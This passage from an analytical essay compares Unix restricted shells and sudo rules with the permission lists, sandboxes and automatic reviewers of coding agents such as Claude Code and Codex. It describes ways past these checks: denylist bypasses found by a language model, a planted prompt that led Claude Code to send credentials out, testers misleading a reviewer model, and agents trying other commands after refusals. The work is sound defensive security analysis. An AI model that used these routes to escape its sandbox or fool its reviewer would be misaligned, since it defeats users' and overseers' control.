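| Where a rule comes from | a settings file, or a saved approval for one repository | a rules file, or a saved approval for all the user's projects |
| What the rule describes | the text of a command | the separate words of a command |
| What a wildcard covers | any text, including spaces | no wildcards, but any words may follow the prefix |
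| Joined commands | splits them and requires permission for each | splits simple chains and treats other scripts as a single call to the shell |
| Conflicting rules | deny wins over ask, and ask over allow | forbidden wins over prompt, and prompt over allow |
| No rule matches | asks, in Manual mode | runs the command in the sandbox and asks if it needs to leave |
| Sandbox | the user turns it on | on by default |

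### The sandbox beside the list

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, and users turn it on with the command `/sandbox`. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a command can then write only to the working directory and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that checks each connection against a list of permitted domains. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send the user's keys to another machine. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

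Turning on the sandbox also makes the approval list a set of exceptions to it, as in Codex. By default, Claude Code then runs most sandboxed commands without prompting, even if the user has a rule requiring approval for every shell command. More specific rules, such as one requiring approval for `git push *`, still trigger a prompt.

The sandbox is weaker than it may appear if software outside it can make exceptions. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that Claude Code has such a component, which decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's limits. A persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click can therefore lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, partly because Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to be able to judge shell commands.

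A list of permitted domains can also grant more than its author intended. After someone showed that files could leave Cowork through a permitted domain, Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting every function available there. An administrator who lists a program in sudoers likewise has to consider everything that program can do.

OpenAI is testing named permission profiles for Codex, and these can't be combined with the older sandbox settings. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a `sandbox_mode` line in any loaded configuration file normally makes Codex use the older settings instead. Someone who writes a strict profile but forgets to remove that line may therefore be working under different limits from the ones they think they set.

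### What the vendors do not promise

Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule covers the form of the command that the model usually produces, and may not match the same program started in another way. Similarly, Claude Code applies rules that forbid reading a file to its own file tools and to commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. For limits that must hold regardless of the command's text, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox.

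Anthropic also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule that allows `curl`, a program for fetching web pages, only for GitHub addresses, but fails to match many ordinary ways of writing the same request. A missed match in an allow rule only causes an extra prompt. It does more harm in a deny rule, as with sudo's exclusions.

For more precise control, a user can write a hook, a program that Claude Code calls before each action and that can inspect the full request. A hook can block a command that a rule allows, but its approval does not override a deny rule. Like McFerrin's wrapper, a hook works only as well as its author understands the commands.

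Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules. Instructions in the user's prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions, affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

OpenAI describes its rules as experimental. It recommends narrow prefixes such as `["cargo", "test"]`, which runs a Rust project's tests, over broad ones such as `["python"]` or `["curl"]`, because a broad rule often removes the boundary that approvals are supposed to guard. Researchers have reported flaws in the permission systems of coding agents, and vendors have changed those systems in response.

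### How often users say yes

Permission prompts work only if users consider their answers. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of prompts, and it reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. It says people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

All the published figures come from the vendors' measurements of their own products:

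| Finding | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|
| Users approve about 93% of prompts | Anthropic, from Claude Code telemetry |
| Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones | Anthropic, from anonymised usage data |
| The sandbox reduces prompts by 84% | Anthropic, from its internal use by October 2025 |
| 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox | OpenAI, in an illustrative snapshot of internal use |
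| An automatic reviewer reduces stops for human approval about 200-fold | OpenAI, in internal use |

The 93 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive, because users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if the agent mostly proposed sensible commands. Distinguishing careful users from inattentive ones would require knowing how many of the approved commands were harmful, or how often users notice a harmful command among harmless ones, and Anthropic gives neither figure. It also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may have shifted from checking individual commands to monitoring the work as a whole, although Anthropic notes that this requires them to notice when something goes wrong.

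The 84 percent reduction left about one prompt in six. Anthropic's staff may work differently from its customers, and the company did not publish the number of sessions or the kinds of tasks. Still, a reduction is unsurprising, since the sandbox removes the need to ask about commands that stay within its limits. The remaining prompts should more often concern something that matters.

A user who understands every command may still approve a harmful task. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send login credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude carried it out 24 times. The request came from the legitimate user, so nothing about it looked like an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

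### Replacing the user with a second model

OpenAI goes further by letting a second agent answer the approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how this reviewer judges requests to leave the sandbox, based on what the user asked for and what damage the action could do. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The 200-fold reduction therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the sandbox, and it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 84 percent.

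The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests from March 2026, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Because a program doesn't get tired, this supports the view that most requests are harmless, though the sample contained only requests that users had also approved. OpenAI tested the reviewer's refusals separately on artificial cases. It refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from malicious instructions in material the agent had read. The second figure fell to 90.2 percent when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to that group. OpenAI says that most of the actions the reviewer missed there were not serious enough to refuse.

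Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these weaknesses, but does not expect such a system to ever provide firm guarantees. Anthropic similarly acknowledges limits in Claude Code's auto mode, which stops about 83 percent of overeager actions before they run. The companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which reviewer is better.

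Neither reviewer helps if a rule has already permitted the command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command that begins with `python` outside the sandbox, and they attribute such rules to frustration with constant prompts. A rule that covers every `python` command permits almost anything the user's account can do, because Python is a general programming language. One configuration file automatically approved `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

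## Which lessons carry over to coding agents, and which do not

A rule that lets Codex run every `python` command outside its sandbox resembles a sudoers rule that lets someone run an editor as root, because both Python and the editor can start any other program. But the sudoers rule gives the user rights they did not have, while the Codex rule lets the agent do only what its user could already do.

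### Four differences between sudo and an approval list

Sudo controls who may run commands as another user, so a bad rule may give someone control of the whole machine, including other people's files. A bad rule for an agent usually exposes only the files and accounts of the programmer who started it, though on a laptop with one user, that may be everything of value. Gregory points out in *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All* that Docker works through a background process that has root's rights by default. An agent allowed to run `docker` commands may therefore be able to act as root. The agent also inherits its user's sudo rules, so a `NOPASSWD` entry that saves the developer from typing a password works for the agent too.

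Sudo refuses an unlisted command and logs the attempt. According to Arch Linux, it also mails an administrator if the caller does not appear in sudoers at all. Claude Code in Manual mode asks the person at the keyboard. If the list is too short, that person loses a few seconds instead of waiting a day for an administrator, so the list can start almost empty. But the person who decides is also the one waiting for the work to finish. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* list as a common misunderstanding the idea that users are safer the more often the agent asks.

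**How rules get written.** Administrators normally edit sudoers with `visudo`, which locks the file and checks its syntax, and they can give a rule an end date with `NOTAFTER`. Developers often save a coding agent's rule by choosing an option in a prompt while thinking about something else, and software may then determine how much the rule covers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, reports that when a user chooses "always allow" in the open-source agent OpenCode, a table of about 130 entries generated by a language model determines how many words of the command to keep. OpenCode keeps two for `git`, so approving one commit this way produces the rule `git commit *`. That is narrower than the `git *` a hurried person might write, but nobody has considered whether every option of `git commit` is acceptable. NVIDIA recommends asking every time, instead of saving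 an approval, for anything that would breach a sandbox's isolation.

When a person runs a command through sudo, the log records who ran it, and that person may have to explain it. A coding agent, however, reads repository files, build logs and bug reports, and *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) explains that text in them can steer the commands the agent proposes. A developer who trusts the model as an administrator trusts a colleague may therefore still run a stranger's command.

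### Taking features out of a shell

Ritchie's remark, reported by Spencer, was about shells made by removing features from the regular one. Coding agents leave the shell intact and check each line before passing it to the shell. But the exceptions that Claude Code attaches to its read-only commands look much like Bash's fifteen prohibitions, since each covers a feature that would otherwise get past the check.

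Unlike `rsh`, agents also don't interpret the text that they check. All eight that Li examined passed the approved text to a separate shell, which read it again. Li ran every test line through the agent's own checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when a checker allowed a line whose effects broke the policy. The violations came from how the checkers split the text, what permitted programs did with their arguments, and when a sandbox applied. Li also counted 171 public advisories about bypassing agents' shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, although 113 of them concerned a single agent, OpenClaw.

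Li's remedy, ShellPlan, supports a small part of Bash's language instead of trying to restrict the full language. It turns a command line into a list of programs and arguments, checks the arguments against a description of each program's permitted uses, and starts the programs through `execve` without a shell, so only one program reads the line. ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 test attacks. Ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with it and 93 without any guard, and smaller models accounted for most of the loss. These are good results, but Li assembled both the tests and the defence, and did not count reading a file outside the project as a failure, which leaves out the theft of keys.

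Some programmers have considered running agents in an actual restricted shell. One who raised the idea on Hacker News did not feel able to assess all the ways around such a shell and was unsure how far the restrictions of `rbash` reach. These doubts seem a sound reason to look elsewhere, since Bash's developers were still closing gaps in those restrictions in 2025.

### What a permitted program can do

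The shell escape in `vi` was a side feature, but many development tools exist to run code that somebody else has written, so the problem is worse for agents.

Gregory, a software engineer, reviewed the commands that his colleagues want Claude Code to run without asking. A unit test can start any program. `make` and `pnpm run` execute whatever commands the project's files define. `eslint`, which checks JavaScript for mistakes, can read its settings from a file that is a JavaScript program. He concluded that permitting a few such commands, together with file edits, often amounts to permitting every command. He compared this to Unix, where many programs "were not designed to isolate user privileges", and noted that nobody designed development tools with a malicious developer in mind either.

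AlpacaX's *Command filtering fails two ways*, a post on a software vendor's blog, draws a similar comparison with GTFOBins. GTFOBins catalogues hundreds of ordinary Unix programs whose documented features let people break out of restricted accounts. AlpacaX argues that denylists fail because nobody can list every such program, and that allowlists fail as soon as they include `make`, `docker` or `go test`.

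Li's measurements support this. Each of the eight checkers permitted supposedly read-only programs whose arguments made them write files or start other programs, in 9 to 47 of 55 test cases. An administrator of restricted accounts could leave `vi` off the list even if users complained, but a coding agent whose list omits the test runner can't find out whether its code works.

### Wildcards and exclusions

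Users of Claude Code and Codex can permit more arguments than they intended, like the administrator whose sudoers rule was meant for reading one log. The mistake usually does less harm here, because an overly broad rule removes a prompt or a sandbox but does not grant root access. It is also easy to avoid for a command that never varies. Someone who always runs the tests the same way could save a rule for `npm test` without an asterisk. But Claude Code's prompt offers `npm test *`, and most people will presumably accept that.

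Exclusions in sudoers are only advisory because a user can usually get the same result with another command. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how far this is true of agents. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects and worked out which file operations each list was meant to block. A language model then proposed other commands with the same effect, and Chen and Lin tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed to block everything they were meant to. Closing the gaps would have required adding 217 commands on average.

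Some people who wrote denylists did not know the less common commands. Others knew a general-purpose program could cause harm but left it off the list because the agent needed it for legitimate work. More careful writers could fix the first problem, but banning general-purpose programs would keep the agent from doing its work, which is the dilemma De Bra described for restricted accounts in 1988.

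The study counts a list as fragile if it misses a single command, however unlikely an agent is to use that command. It also assumes an attacker who knows the list and can dictate what the agent proposes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a command that slips past a deny rule normally still brings up a prompt, whereas sudo would run bill's renamed shell. Chen and Lin consider the prompt a weak barrier because users approve most requests, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove that. But if the user has chosen a mode that runs unlisted commands without asking, only a sandbox can still restrict a command the deny rule misses.

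### Files that the agent writes and then runs

UNIX System III's scheme depended on restricted users being unable to write and execute files in the same directory, which a careful administrator could come close to ensuring. No setup can ensure this for a coding agent, because its work requires writing and executing files in the same directory.

A coding agent edits a source file, compiles it, runs the tests, and edits the file again in response to errors, all in the same project. Suppose the agent may edit files without asking, and the approval list contains only `go test`, which runs the tests of a project written in the Go programming language. Since a test can start any program, the agent can run anything by writing it into a test. The developer meant to permit both the edits and the test runs, but together they leave the list limiting almost nothing.

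Gregory also describes how an agent's code can run without the agent issuing a command, which leaves nothing to check against the approval list. Many web developers keep a program running that rebuilds their site whenever a file changes. If the agent saves a file that this program executes, the agent's code runs. The administrator of a restricted account would have had the same problem if root ran a nightly script that the user could edit.

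A user can restore the barrier by reading every edit, including edits to tests, before approving it. Claude Code's Manual mode allows this. Gregory found that approving each edit took a lot of time, and much of the tools' appeal for him was how quickly they could change code and check the result.

Sudo's digests don't help with source code either, because they stop a file from running once it has changed, and the agent's job is to change files. Protecting files makes more sense when the agent has no reason to change them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Git work that has a shell but may not change Git's configuration or write to the directory of scripts that Git runs automatically.

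The 1980 warning therefore applies in full, but the remedy is not available. A developer can instead limit the rights with which the agent's code runs. In a Hacker News discussion of Gregory's article, one commenter wrote that test code is just code and that they knew of no language that sandboxed it in a meaningful way. Another replied that the build tool Bazel gives tests read-only access to the machine's files, except in `/tmp`. Even so, the agent's files remain after the session, and if the developer later runs the same tests in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs outside whatever had confined the agent.

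### Blocking child processes

Sudo's NOEXEC tag suits pagers, but most build and test tools have to start other programs. `make` runs a list of commands, `cargo` calls the Rust compiler, and `npm test` starts whatever test program the project uses. AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026) includes compilers, linters, `make`, `cargo` and `npm` in the minimum an agent needs to be useful. Under NOEXEC, these tools would start, then fail when they tried to run another program. If the agent's software applied NOEXEC to the shell, the agent could run only the shell's built-in commands.

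The mechanism might still help a little with Claude Code's read-only commands. A kernel filter that blocks child processes would stop options such as `find -exec`, however they are written. It would not stop a program from writing files, so Claude Code would still need to check the command text for options that do.

INTERCEPT, which checks child processes instead of forbidding them, fits agents better. OpenAI publishes a similar experimental shell tool, which uses a modified Bash to check each `execve` call against Codex's rules. By then Bash has already expanded the variables and wildcards, so the rules apply to the actual argument vector, as in sudo. Because the modification is in Bash, it presumably misses programs that `make` or a test starts on its own. It also can't catch built-in commands, which was the most serious gap in INTERCEPT because the shell ran as root. OpenAI's modified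 Bash runs in a sandbox, so its built-in commands can write only where the sandbox allows.

Enforcement below the shell transfers best of all the older methods. Buck left `vi` intact and limited what it could reach, and a sandbox does the same for a compiler and every process that a build starts. Li ran 83 test lines in Codex's read-only sandbox without any allow rules. Of these, 55 used the arguments of permitted programs and 28 used changes to the project's files. None left a changed file behind, although the vendors' checkers had allowed many of the same lines. The test covered only lasting changes to files, and an agent that builds software needs a sandbox in which it can write. Still, the result did not depend on reading the command correctly. Zed's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for a code editor with its own agent, gives a similar reason for using operating system limits and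 describes permission rules as "of limited use" when the agent runs a complicated script.

The "as whom" part of a sudo rule could serve the same purpose, since it can lower a command's rights as well as raise them. A commenter on Hacker News runs agents under separate, restricted user accounts and reports that this works very well, apart from a little friction and occasional confusion by the agent. The kernel then checks the agent's access to files as it would any other user's, without a command list.

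Confinement also makes an agent less useful. Anthropic runs code for its chat service claude.ai in a temporary container without access to the user's files, and acknowledges that this limits what Claude can do as well as the damage it can cause. A sandbox also doesn't protect systems that the administrator lets the agent reach. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, warns that an agent in a carefully restricted container can still run programs on a database server if someone has given it a superuser database account.

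### A few commands built for the purpose

git-shell has lasted partly because its users control little more than the name of a repository. An agent that writes software needs more than that, but many agents do narrower work. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, each agent has a role with a fixed set of tools. Agents that explore or review code can read and search files but have no shell. Agents that write documentation can also edit files within declared paths, and they have no shell either. Before each write, the software simplifies the path, checks how it begins and rejects any remaining `..`, which handles several spellings that got past McFerrin's wrapper in 1984.

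The file tools in Claude Code also handle symbolic links, which none of the argument checks for McFerrin's wrapper could detect. According to Anthropic, an allow rule for reading or editing applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match the rule, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. For web pages, Anthropic suggests its WebFetch tool, whose rules name a domain, as more reliable than patterns for `curl`. But WebFetch rules don't keep the agent from reaching other domains if it can also run `curl` in a shell. A user who wants to rely on the narrow tools can deny the shell tool entirely, and Claude Code then removes it from the model's context.

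*coding_tools/allowlist.rs* (Shook, 2026) describes a set of command-line tools for agents that is closer to git-shell. Two of the tools can start other programs, but only those on a list compiled into the tool, so an agent can't extend the list while it works. An earlier version could run a line of shell text if the list permitted `sh`. The newer version has no shell mode and starts each program directly. Shook described the earlier list as a guard against unintended side effects, not a sandbox.

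The sample sudoers file contains a similar rule that lets anyone mount a CD-ROM with one exact `mount` command, whose options include one that disables set-user-ID programs on the disc. An equally exact rule that lets a coding agent run a project's deployment script could be less restrictive, because the agent may be able to edit the script, whereas ordinary users can't edit `mount`. The developer would have to keep the script somewhere the agent can't write.

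### What an imperfect list is good for

A supporter of approval lists can answer many of these objections by saying that the list doesn't have to stop anyone. It saves the user from approving `npm test` forty times a day, even if people can get around it. It can also prevent accidents, the one use that Schaefer still saw for restricted zsh.

Accidents are probably more common than attacks, because an agent can make a mistake in any session, while an attack requires somebody to place text where the agent will read it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted a developer's entire home directory with a single command. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in such stories, and they don't show how often accidents happen.

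A deny rule can prevent this kind of accident if the agent writes the command in the usual way. Gregory expects Claude Code to propose a plain `curl` command more often than one hidden inside a build command, though he had found no good way to measure the difference. But one misunderstanding listed in UT Austin's slides is that a deny rule for `rm -rf` means the agent can never delete the user's files.

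Rules that match a command's text are also poor at catching an acceptable command run on the wrong target. Gregory's team expects agents to run `psql`, a database client, on a test database in a container. Running it on a production database could be disastrous, and the text of the two commands may be almost identical.

Whether a loose allowlist does harm depends on what else limits the command. In Claude Code's Manual mode without the sandbox, an allow rule removes the main check on a shell command, and in Codex it removes the sandbox. Mistakes in a list that only reduces prompts are safe if a sandbox still applies to the listed commands. Without a sandbox, the developer has to consider the worst that each command could do.

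### Beginners and wizards

A coding agent fits neither of Zimmermann's groups well, the Unix wizards or the beginner students. Like a student doing an assignment, it normally has a task to finish and no reason to attack the machine, but its knowledge of Unix commands is closer to a wizard's.

Chen and Lin's study is evidence that language models know ways around command denylists. They asked a model to find commands that would get past the lists, and it did, correcting its failed proposals after seeing the results. They write that no traditional technique could have proposed so many good candidates. But because they asked for bypasses, their results don't show how often an agent would look for one after a refusal.

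Alderson expects agents to get around restrictions more often as models improve, "because they just want to get the job done" rather than out of malice. When `rsh` refused a student's command, the student might have asked the staff for help. An agent may instead try another command with the same effect, and a denylist will often leave one available. Persistence can also be harmless, as when Codex found safer ways to continue after some of the refusals at OpenAI.

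Unlike sudo, Claude Code lets the user explain a refusal. If the user adds a comment, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason, and the model continues working. If the model follows it, a comment such as "leave the production database alone" covers every command that could reach the database, including those that no rule mentions.

If planted text steers the agent, the allowlist has to restrict an agent with expert knowledge that is carrying out an attacker's intentions. The developer usually can't tell beforehand in which session this will happen. A list good enough to restrict beginners is reasonable protection for files that also exist elsewhere, but not for passwords and keys.

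### Verdicts

| Lesson | Where it comes from | Does it carry over to coding agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features from a full shell fails | `rsh`, restricted Bash and restricted zsh | Yes. Agents also check text that a separate shell then reads again |
| A permitted name does not limit what the program does | `vi`, `env`, `procmail` | Yes, and more strongly, because development tools exist to run code |
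| Wildcards admit more than intended | the sudoers rule for `/var/log/messages*` | Yes, though the mistake usually costs less |
| Exclusions are advisory | bill's and jill's sudoers rules | Yes. They can still prevent accidents |
| Users must not be able to write what they can execute | the System III manual | The warning does, but the remedy does not, because agents have to write code and run it |
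| Blocking child processes contains shell escapes | NOEXEC | Mostly not, because builds and tests need child processes. Sandbox limits that cover all of them work better |
| A few purpose-built commands hold up best | git-shell | Yes for narrow roles and single risky actions, but not for general programming |
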